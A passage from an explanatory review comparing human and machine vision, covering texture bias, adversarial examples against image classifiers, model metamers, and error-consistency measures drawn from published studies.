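There is some evidence that brains also have texture-based representations, and if they do, such representations in CNNs would be weak evidence against human-like vision. Geirhos and colleagues cite two 2018 studies of the ventral stream, the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. These suggest that CNNs predict its activity largely because both represent texture, rather than because both represent contours. In 2022 Jagadeesh and Gardner described the representation of objects in human visual cortex as "texture-like".

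Yet people choose shape 96% of the time. If both findings are right, people must also use information about how features are arranged, perhaps at a later stage or in another part of the brain. This complicates the argument based on the boat called "tree", because a network and a brain could represent surfaces similarly at one stage and still give different answers.

de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, compare people and networks on texture itself. They took photographs of textures, such as braided material, and used three programs to make artificial versions of each, from crude black-and-white patterns to convincing imitations. They then showed 51 people three pictures at a time for a fifth of a second. Two pictures were of one type and the third of another, and people had to find the odd one out. People easily picked out the crude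 patterns but often confused the other types with each other.

To measure whether each network also represented those types similarly, the researchers checked whether textures that were close neighbours in one version were still close neighbours in another. Three vision transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, matched the pattern of human confusions. VGG-19 did not, because it represented all four types as largely unrelated.

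de Paolis and colleagues suggest that architecture, meaning how a network's parts connect, is the main reason. Their evidence for that is thin. VGG-19 was the only CNN they tested, and with four types of texture there are only six pairs, so each correlation with people rests on six points. They describe all four models as sharing ImageNet as training data, but CLIP learned from a much larger collection of images with text. They also averaged each transformer's values over the whole picture, but apparently not VGG-19's. Averaging discards position, which is exactly what makes two samples of the same texture look alike.

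The result still fits poorly with the simple view that machines see texture and people see shape. VGG-19 did badly on Baker's shape tests, but it doesn't represent texture as people do either. In earlier work this year, de Paolis and other colleagues found that how well a CNN represents textures is unrelated to its scores on standard measures of similarity to biological vision. Those measures mostly concern objects, so a network can score well on them and still differ from people in how it represents surfaces.

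### Data, objective or architecture

Training data is the best-supported explanation for texture bias, because researchers have changed the pictures while keeping the network the same. Repainting the photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The infant schedule raised shape bias in all nine architectures that Lu and colleagues tried, including both CNNs and transformers. Shape bias was lower when the schedule was shuffled than when it ran in order from birth to adulthood. A network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, had a texture bias similar to that of networks trained on ImageNet, so the bias is not specific to ImageNet.

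The training objective, meaning what the network must get right during training, probably matters too. SigLIP and the label-trained transformer in the anagram test have the same basic design and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (75% and 76%), but SigLIP scored 78% on the anagrams and the label-trained model 24%. Doshi and colleagues credit objectives that make a network relate part of a picture to the whole. DINOv2, for example, learns to give a small crop the same representation as a larger view of the same picture. But SigLIP also learned from different images, so its comparison with the label-trained model can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. According to Burgert and colleagues, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that objectives and ways of altering the training pictures affect texture bias more than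 architecture does.

Architecture matters most for seeing the whole object. A BagNet can't do it however it is trained, because it never combines distant parts of a picture. Switching from a CNN to a transformer isn't enough, since the label-trained CNN scored 17% and the label-trained transformer 24%. But changing how that transformer encodes the relative positions of patches raised its score to over 51%.

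Baker's suspicion that CNNs can't learn overall shape looks too pessimistic, though it has some basis. Lu and colleagues tested their networks on scenes whose elements together form a hidden shape, which people spot effortlessly. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 9% of the pictures, one trained on repainted photographs in 14%, and one trained with the infant schedule in 36%.

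## Images altered to fool a model

A change that people hardly notice can mislead an image classifier. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly. Pixel values changed by less than 2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. The pictures looked the same as before, but AlexNet now labelled them "ostrich".

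An adversarial example is an image that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The cat image that a classifier labeled guacamole in 2017 was one. Szegedy and colleagues used the network's own arithmetic to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

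Random changes to an image do much less damage than changes designed to fool a model. In one experiment, a network still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right after so much random noise was added that people could barely read them. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one network also caused a smaller one to make errors 20% of the time, while stronger random noise caused it no errors.

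An adversarial example is the result of a search for changes that make a model misclassify an image, so it doesn't show how often the model misclassifies ordinary pictures. It is more useful as evidence of which patterns the model responds to.

### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started with images that showed no object. Their program made small random changes to the images and kept any that AlexNet scored higher for some label than every earlier image. After thousands of rounds, AlexNet labeled some of them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence, although people saw only static or abstract patterns.

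Pictures of static were harder to evolve than pictures built from regular shapes and repeated patterns. After 20,000 rounds, the program had produced static that the model classified with at least 99% confidence for only 45 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the median confidence was about 22%. With the patterned pictures, the median reached 88% after 5,000 rounds.

The patterned pictures often make some sense to a person who knows the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. A picture can get the label "baseball" without showing a ball, because it needs only the features that set baseballs apart from the other 999 categories. Many pictures repeat such a feature, and erasing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. The network seems to have added up the parts and made little use of the whole object,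 as VGG-19 did with the rearranged silhouettes.

The high confidence comes partly from softmax, which forces the percentages to add up to 100 even if none of the labels fits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a digit-recognising network on 10,000 pictures of random noise. The network assigned some digit more than 50% confidence on 98% of them. When they replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each digit, which allowed the network to reject every digit, the figure fell to 68%.

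### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues also offered a simple explanation for adversarial examples: a great many tiny effects can add up to a large one. The explanation is easiest to follow in the most basic classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values.

Suppose the image measures 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. That makes 150,528 input numbers, which are scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the weights for "tree" have an average size of 0.01, ignoring plus and minus signs. Now raise every input that has a positive weight by 1/255, which is the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and lower every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds only about 0.00004 to the score for "tree", but together they add

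150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If "boat" and "tree" were the only two labels and "boat" was 4 points ahead, softmax gave "boat" 98%. If the score for "boat" stays the same, "tree" is now 1.9 points ahead and gets 87%.

The changes are so effective because of their direction. If every input moved up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score for "tree" would typically move by only about 0.015. The number of inputs also matters. A 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the same careful change would add only 0.12 to the score.

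A deep network is not a single weighted sum. But Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make networks behave much like one, because such networks are easier to train. They tested this with a method that treats a network as if it were linear near a given picture. It works out whether raising each pixel would increase the network's error, then moves all the pixels by the same amount in the harmful direction. On handwritten digits, this made a deep network wrong 89.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 97.6%. (The changes were as large as a quarter of the range from black to white, so people could see them, but they could still read the digits easily.)

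The explanation also accounts for different models making the same mistakes. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, a change that fools one will fool the others. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

Later measurements contradict the strict version of this account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear between a picture and its altered version than in a random direction. Small effects can still add up in a nonlinear network, but the multiplication above is only a rough estimate of how much. It also doesn't explain why a network would give weight to such faint patterns.

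### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks use these patterns because they help them classify ordinary photographs.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories.
2. They chose a new label for each training picture. A frog might get "ship".
3. They altered the picture very slightly, until the classifier labelled it "ship". To a person, it still showed a frog.
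4. They stored the altered picture with the label "ship". The whole training set now looked mislabelled to people.
5. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new classifier on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

A person who learned the categories from this training set would do terribly on the test, but the new classifiers did surprisingly well on both CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet.

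| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is the more impressive of the two results because, under the fixed rule, every frog was labeled a ship in training. A classifier that relied on what people see in the images would have called every frog in the test a ship and scored zero. The actual classifier could only get images right by using the faint patterns instead of the visible objects.

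Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful but non-robust features. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number, and give each image a label y of +1 or −1, such as +1 for "boat" and −1 for "tree". A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after the most harmful small change to each image. For example, a feature that tracks hulls might average 0.6 on ordinary photographs and 0.5 after the worst changes. A faint pattern in the pixels might also average 0.6 on ordinary photographs but fall to −0.7 after the worst changes. Ordinary training rewards both features equally because it never includes the harmful changes.

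The team also tried removing the non-robust features. They took a network trained to resist alterations and used it to make a version of each training picture that kept mainly the features this network used. A new classifier trained on those pictures in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly resistant to alterations. When they made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. So the weakness comes at least partly from the photographs, not only from the network's design or training method.

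These experiments are good evidence that networks use real regularities in photographs that people can't see or don't use. This supports the claim that networks recognise objects differently from people. The results fit poorly with the idea that networks have learned only nonsense, since the faint patterns alone were enough to sort most of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly.

Some adversarial examples, however, exploit no useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher, Nakkiran, built examples like this, and that a classifier can't learn anything general from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", flaws specific to one set of weights. They reveal much less about how networks in general recognise things.

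### Whether people respond to the same changes

People can often guess a network's wrong answers, which suggests that the patterns that fool networks mean something to people. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) reports eight experiments on this, with about 1,800 people. In one, people saw 48 of Nguyen's patterned pictures and had to guess which of two labels a machine had chosen. One was AlexNet's label and the other came from a different picture. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

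People might have managed this by matching colours, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. So Zhou and Firestone ran another experiment in which people chose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People still favoured the first choice for 71% of the pictures. Other participants were asked what each picture was and given all 48 labels to choose from. They agreed with AlexNet more often than chance on 81% of the pictures.

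Those last two percentages count a picture as a success even if people beat chance only slightly. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds only weak agreement in the same results, with large differences between people and between pictures. It also reports five new experiments, in which agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of pictures and labels. People seldom agreed with the machine when the other labels also matched the picture's superficial features, such as its colour. The original result is probably better evidence that people can make educated guesses than that they see pictures the way networks do.

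Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier's answer can't express this distinction, so "bagel" might mean only that the blob looks more like a bagel than like anything else on its list of labels.

In the best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a network labelled a picture of a panda "gibbon" after an invisible change. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could guess that label. They point out that such changes are often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. People's failure to notice them may therefore reflect the limits of eyes and screens more than how people recognise objects.

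Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made larger changes, of up to 40 steps out of 255. They designed the changes to fool ten networks at once, because such changes are the most likely to fool new networks too, and added a filter that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. Each of 38 people saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by bursts of visual noise, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

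Any disturbance might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers compared each altered picture with one that had the same pattern added upside down. Each person was tested on up to three pairs of labels, which gave 91 combinations of person and pair. In 61 of these, the person was less accurate when the pattern was the right way up. In a further test, neither label was correct. For example, people had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the researchers had altered the picture towards "dog". More than half the time, people chose the label that the alteration favoured, and a general loss of picture quality can't explain that.

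The effect on people was far smaller than the effect on machines. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of people, in which the alterations raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down patterns. Elsayed's alterations fooled two networks between 57% and 89% of the time, although neither network had been used to make them. Some of the effect on people may come from the alterations covering up important details. With no time limit, people still made more cat-and-dog errors on the altered pictures (13.5%) than on the controls with upside-down patterns (8.9%).

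Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments. They saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named object, such as a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. In one experiment, the researchers had altered one version towards the named object and the other towards a different object. People had no obvious reason to prefer either version.

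People chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the change, and networks that rely more on shape matched people better.

These patterns can influence human vision, but only very slightly. They affected people mainly when the people had only a glimpse of a picture or had to choose between two nearly identical versions of it, whereas a network may switch from a correct label to a wrong one however clear the picture is. People and networks therefore differ partly in how much weight they give each kind of evidence, much as using water as a clue to boats differs from relying on it.

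### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

An adversarial example looks like the original picture to people but not to a network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues at MIT looked for the reverse, pictures that a network treats as the same but that look different to people. They call these pictures model metamers.

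Researchers recorded the values inside a network at a chosen stage as it processed an ordinary photograph. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same values at that stage. Every later stage depends only on those values, so the network gave both pictures the same label.

The researchers made metamers for ten networks, five of them trained on larger collections than ImageNet. About 20 people took each of two tests, in which they sorted the metamers and the original photographs into 16 categories. They often recognised metamers from the networks' early stages, which still resembled the photographs. They did little better than guessing on metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise.

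Metamers bear directly on the claim that networks represent objects differently from people. When a network labels a boat "tree", its representation may have been good and a later step may have gone wrong. A late-stage metamer shows that the representation itself has lost something, because a network can represent a photograph of a boat and a field of noise in almost the same way. The fixed list of labels can't explain this, since Feather and colleagues found the same problem in networks that had learned without labels. They also found it in speech-recognition networks.

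A metamer is an image generated to produce the same responses in a network as a natural image. Much of what makes metamers hard for people to recognise is specific to each network. People were more likely to recognise a metamer if other networks could recognise it too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this finding by generating images that match the original's responses in several networks at once. These images can look natural and recognisable even when the match is at the networks' late stages.

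The search method also affects what researchers find. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a different way to search for pictures that leave a late stage unchanged. Other networks recognised these pictures far more often than they recognised ordinary metamers. A network can treat both a recognisable picture and a field of noise as equivalent to the same photograph, and each method may find a different one. The recognisable pictures don't refute the original finding, because a human-like representation should not treat the noise as equivalent to the photograph.

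Changes to a network's training or design made its metamers easier for people to recognise, but the metamers from every network that Feather and colleagues tested remained much harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the most helpful change was adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training set.

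### How well the defences work

Adversarial training also defends against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Simpler measures hardly helped. A network trained on digits with random noise still got 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits wrong, and twelve networks that pooled their answers got 91% wrong when the alterations targeted the whole group.

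These results come from small networks and one quick way of altering digits, so they don't show how well the chat assistants of 2026 would resist altered images. Photographs proved harder to protect in 2018, when Elsayed's alterations fooled two networks, one of which had already gone through adversarial training. Those alterations were larger than usual, however.

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, a drawback that *Ignition Phase* (2025) still describes as common. The results from Ilyas and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network ignores faint patterns that help to identify objects. They also describe an artificial task on which a network can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly resistant, so the trade-off can be avoided in at least some cases.

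Altered photographs sometimes mislead people too, so human accuracy on the same pictures may be a fairer target for models than perfect resistance. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) therefore combines a human evaluation with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to factors such as its size and the amount of training data.

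Other differences between networks and people have shrunk much faster. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from about 2% in 2019 to about 90% in 2022, and the shape bias of some models reached the human range by 2023. Veerabadran and colleagues note that larger networks and training sets have narrowed the gap on damaged images, and that machines now outperform people on images with some kinds of noise. Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013, and researchers were still working out their causes in January 2026.

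The comparison is a little unfair to the networks, because ImageNet-A is a fixed set of photographs, while adversarial examples come from a new search against each network tested. Nguyen and colleagues trained digit-recognising networks to put fooling images in a separate category. The networks learned to recognise the old fooling images, but a new search always found more, even after many rounds of retraining. If someone rebuilt ImageNet-A for each new classifier, scores on it would stay low too.

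Rebuilding ImageNet-A would mean finding photographs that the classifier already gets wrong, and a better classifier would leave fewer of them. An adversarial search can instead start from a photograph that the network recognises easily and make the network misclassify it with a change that people ignore. If networks become more resistant, these searches should fail more often, or succeed only with changes large enough to mislead people as well.

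## Comparing the errors and groupings of people and machines

A person and a classifier could each recognise 90 out of 100 photographs and miss a different 10, so equal accuracy is poor evidence that they recognise objects in the same way. The argument about the boat labelled "tree" concerns which pictures a system gets wrong and what it calls them. Researchers can study both by giving people and machines the same pictures and comparing their answers one by one.

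### Confusion tables

A confusion table shows how often an observer gave each answer to each kind of object. Suppose a person and two classifiers label the same 100 photographs of boats. The invented results below would form one row of each observer's table, and photographs of cars and trees would supply the other rows.

| Observer | "boat" | "car" | "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90 | 9 | 1 |
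| Classifier A | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Classifier B | 80 | 2 | 18 |

The two classifiers are equally accurate. But classifier A mostly makes the same kind of error as the person, mistaking a boat for another vehicle, while classifier B mistakes boats for trees.

Breaking a score down by category can also help explain why it is low. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children and nine adults on pictures from 16 categories. The youngest children, aged four to six, recognised only 36% of the undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but they were nearly as good as adults with cars and aeroplanes. Their lower overall score seems to come from a few categories they hadn't yet learned well, rather than from weaker vision in general.

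A confusion table pools all the photographs of one kind of object, so it doesn't show whether a person and a classifier got the same photographs wrong. Classifier A might have recognised every boat that the person missed.

### People, monkeys and networks

Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*, measured how much this pooling hides. They made greyscale pictures of 24 objects by placing a computer model of each one, at a random angle, size and position, on an unrelated photograph, so a network couldn't recognise an object by its usual surroundings.

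Each picture showed one of 24 objects for a tenth of a second, and the viewer then chose which of two objects, such as a zebra and a dog, had appeared. The researchers collected more than a million answers from 1,472 people online and five macaque monkeys using tablets in their cages. They also retrained the last layer of several networks to choose among the same 24 objects.

The researchers then compared which pairs of objects, such as camels and dogs, were hard to tell apart. The pairs that people found hard were also hard for monkeys and networks. The comparison used a correlation corrected for random variation in the answers, so that an exact copy of the human group would score 1. Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, matched people best.

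| Pattern compared with the human group | Other people | Monkeys | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pairs of objects are hard to tell apart | 0.94 | 0.77 | above 0.8 |
| Which pictures of the same object are hard | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Which pictures are hard with which alternative | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The network looks at least as human-like as a monkey on pairs of objects. A comparison based on raw pixels scored only 0.41 on these pairs, so the network had learned something that people and monkeys have in common. On individual pictures, however, the network is much less human-like than the monkeys. Based on the squared correlations, the monkeys account for about 59% of the explainable variation and the network for about 38%.

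The picture-by-picture comparison is the more demanding test. A network could learn that camels and dogs look alike, as they do to almost any visual system, and still get quite different photographs of camels wrong from the ones people get wrong.

The networks also departed from the human pattern in systematic ways. Networks with very different designs shared about 70% of the variation in these departures, and networks of the same design with different training pictures shared 57%. Rajalingham and colleagues tried several ways to make a network more human-like, including using pictures that were sharp in the middle and blurred towards the edges, as they are on the retina, and adding millions of training pictures in the style of the test. None helped significantly.

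Marmosets are much smaller monkeys than macaques, but the pictures they find difficult match the ones people find difficult almost as closely. In *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques*, the picture-by-picture correlation with people was 0.73 for marmosets and 0.77 for macaques on the same images. A fairly human-like pattern of difficulty evidently requires neither language nor a large brain, so the networks of 2018 lacked something more basic than human knowledge.

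### Counting shared errors

Most later studies use error consistency, which measures how much two observers' errors fall on the same images, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracies alone. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) adapted it from a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's answers to questionnaires.

Suppose a person and a model label the same 100 images. The person mislabels 10 and the model mislabels 20, including 5 that the person also mislabeled.

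| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 | 15 |
| Person wrong | 5 | 5 |

They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so the observed agreement is (75 + 5) / 100 = 0.80. That sounds high, but two observers who are usually right will agree on most images by chance. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, which makes the expected agreement 0.74. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is

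κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means both observers err on exactly the same images. A negative κ means they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

With only 100 images, even a κ of 0.23 could be luck. Two observers whose errors were unrelated, one making 10 and the other 20, would share five or more of them about once in 40 tries. κ also couldn't reach 1 in this example, because the model makes twice as many errors as the person. Even if the model missed every image the person missed, the observed agreement would be 0.90 and κ would be 0.62.

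The formula depends only on whether each answer was right. If the person called the five shared images "ship" and the model called them "tree", κ would still be 0.23. So error consistency can show that a person and a model misclassify the same boats, but it can't distinguish classifier A from classifier B.

Geirhos and colleagues applied it to 16 standard ImageNet networks and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. CORnet-S had done very well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks partly on how well they predict neural activity. The figures below are for the 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

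| Pair of observers | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made much the same errors as an ordinary network, and its errors were no closer to people's than those of AlexNet, which dates from 2012. A network can evidently predict neural activity well without making human-like errors. The networks also agreed with one another more than people did, and two networks from different families reached an agreement score of 0.793 on line drawings.

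How closely networks' errors matched people's depended on the kind of picture. On line drawings, networks and people shared hardly more errors than expected by chance, and networks with better ImageNet scores matched people no more closely. On black silhouettes, networks with better scores did match people more closely. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they matched people less closely, but that result rests on two people, and both the people and the networks made few errors.

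### Children, and networks with larger training sets

The networks in that comparison had all learned from the same 1.3 million photographs, and they were much worse than people at recognising distorted pictures. Huber and colleagues tested five networks, whose training sets ranged from 1.3 million to 3.6 billion images. Three were about as good as people, and the other two were ImageNet networks.

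In one experiment, the researchers turned some of each picture's pixels black or white and told the children that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on them. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.3 seconds. The child then pointed to one of 16 icons on a printed sheet, and the experimenter recorded the answer.

On the noisy pictures, error consistency averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between people and networks. The errors of children aged four to six were therefore much more like those of adults than the networks' errors were, even though some networks recognised more of the pictures than the children did. People also agreed with one another more as the noise increased, perhaps because errors on clean pictures are rare and often accidental, such as pointing to the wrong icon.

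These five networks barely agreed with each other. Their average consistency never rose above 0.18, whereas the networks of 2020 had agreed closely. The most likely reason is that the earlier networks shared their training photographs and most of these five did not, which fits the finding by Rajalingham and colleagues that changing the pictures altered a network's errors more than changing the design. If that is right, "networks make the same mistakes as each other" is largely a fact about ImageNet. (Some of the comparisons with children rest on as few as 20 shared pictures, so individual figures are rough, but the difference between 0.361 and 0.127 is an average over many pairs.)

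The study also estimated how many images each observer had seen. One network was roughly as accurate as teenagers aged 13 to 15 on the distorted pictures, but it had been trained on about 7.2 billion images, counting repeats. A teenager has seen about 779 million, even if every eye movement counts as a new image.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, looked at the effect of larger training sets across many models. The best models matched people's accuracy on most of the distorted pictures. Training sets ten to a thousand times larger often brought a model's errors closer to human errors too, but a substantial gap remained.

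### When hard pictures produce shared errors

Two observers may share errors simply because some pictures are hard for almost anyone. Suppose 80 of 100 photographs are clear and 20 are very dark. Each observer has a 5% chance of misidentifying a clear photograph and a 50% chance of misidentifying a dark one, and their errors are otherwise unrelated.

- Both are right on 80 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 77.2 photographs.
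- Both are wrong on 80 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5.2 photographs.
- The observed agreement is therefore 0.824.
- Each is wrong on 14% of the photographs overall, so the expected agreement is 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.759.

Error consistency (κ) is about 0.27, higher than in the earlier example, although the observers share only a difficulty with dark photographs. One could be a person and the other a program that counts patches of colour. A high κ is therefore limited evidence that two observers recognise things by the same process. Jeffrey Bowers and other psychologists have also made this complaint about comparisons between networks and brains.

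Even if people and machines gave identical answers, that wouldn't show that they reached them in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two computer procedures for sorting a list. They always produce the same result, but by different steps.

A low κ is usually more informative. People and ResNet-50 saw the same cue-conflict images, some of which were presumably harder than others, yet κ between them was only 0.068. If the network recognised objects as people do, it should have found roughly the same images hard. Careless or random errors can also lower κ, which is why studies compare people with each other. κ between two people was 0.331 despite such errors.

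### A scale of difficulty based on people

Averaging over easy and hard pictures can mislead in another way, because a model may resemble people on slightly blurred photographs but not on badly blurred ones. It is also unclear how much blur makes a picture as hard to recognize as a given amount of noise does. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* by ranking distortions according to how much they lowered human accuracy.

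The researchers first converted each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out scores close to 100%. They then calculated

difficulty = (average for distorted pictures − average for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures

On the converted scale, people averaged 2.14 on undistorted pictures, equivalent to about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If blur lowered their accuracy to 70%, the converted score would be 0.85 and the difficulty would be (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. Noise that also lowered their accuracy to 70% would have the same difficulty, even if the pictures looked very different.

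A statistical procedure sorted the distortions into four groups, which correspond to people having little or no difficulty, mild difficulty, severe difficulty and a complete inability to recognise the pictures. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of the comparison with models because comparing guesses reveals little.

They also used misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers chose the same wrong label for the pictures they both got wrong, again allowing for chance. It would distinguish the classifier that mistakes boats for cars from the one that mistakes them for trees. The two measures can give different results. For example, people agreed closely on which very faint, low-contrast pictures were unrecognisable but hardly at all on what to call them.

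The study covered 31 models. It divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other, so a score of 1 would mean that a model agrees with people as much as they agree with each other. The same calculation using only error consistency gives about 0.2 for ResNet-50 on the cue-conflict images and 0.35 for the networks in the study of children, although the pictures differed.

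Models trained on images with text were the most consistent, matching people well under both mild and severe distortion. Convolutional networks matched people better than vision transformers did under mild distortion but worse under severe distortion, where their agreement with people fell almost to zero for blur and one kind of noise. The transformers were the least human-like under mild distortion despite their high accuracy on clear pictures, which illustrates why accuracy is a poor guide to how human-like a model is.

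No model reached the level of human agreement overall. Several came close on misclassification agreement under mild distortion. Mildly distorted pictures often contain what the researchers call a "false lead", something that draws most observers to the same wrong answer. They conclude that errors on such pictures depend more on the image than on the observer. This agreement is partly the effect of hard images described above, but here the images also lead observers to a particular mistake.

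It's hard to tell what made the models trained with text more human-like. These models, versions of CLIP and a similar model called BLIP, had learned from far more images than most of the others, and Xu and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of design from those of training. The study didn't include the chat assistants of 2026, so its figures don't apply to them.

### Whether the best classifiers are becoming less like brains

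Up to a point, networks that did better on ImageNet also resembled primate vision more closely. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) argues that this trend has reversed.

Part of the evidence comes from recordings of neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, a brain region important for recognising objects. Researchers fit the values in one layer of a network to the neurons' responses to some pictures, then test how well the fitted network predicts responses to new ones. These predictions improved with ImageNet accuracy until the networks reached about 70%, where the best explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among networks above 70%, higher accuracy went with worse predictions.

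The reversal also appeared in a separate set of neural recordings. EVA-02, a 2023 classifier that recognised objects more accurately than people, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019. Poor recognition can't explain the decline, because about 30% of the several hundred networks tested were as accurate as people on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels.

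Linsley and colleagues also compared the parts of a picture that people and networks rely on. In an online game called ClickMe, players highlighted the regions that would help a computer recognise an object. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 came closest to the players' choices, accounting for about half of the variation in them. More accurate networks matched people less well, and the researchers say these networks had begun to use other cues, such as background textures.

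The comparison with ClickMe is probably weaker evidence than the comparison with neurons. The networks' maps came from a form of sensitivity analysis, the kind of method that missed the tunnels in the Breakout example, so a poor match could be partly due to inaccuracies in the maps.

None of these comparisons measures shared errors. Linsley and colleagues themselves cite work in which networks made more human-like mistakes as they became more accurate. A network could share more mistakes with people while its internal values became worse at predicting the activity of neurons. CORnet-S showed the reverse, predicting neurons well but making the errors of an ordinary network. The claim that AI becomes less like biological vision as it improves is therefore too broad without a specified measure.

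The researchers also countered the trend by training networks both to give the right label and to rely on the regions that people had highlighted. These networks predicted the neurons' activity better and responded to adversarial changes in a more human-like way. A network can therefore be highly accurate without moving away from human vision, though training for accuracy alone no longer seems to bring it closer.

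### What monkeys can and cannot sort

The most recent comparison of people, monkeys and networks tests broader categories than zebras and dogs. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization* (2026), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues taught three macaques to drag each picture into one of two boxes. The monkeys had to work out the rule, such as animate versus inanimate, from the juice they received for correct choices.

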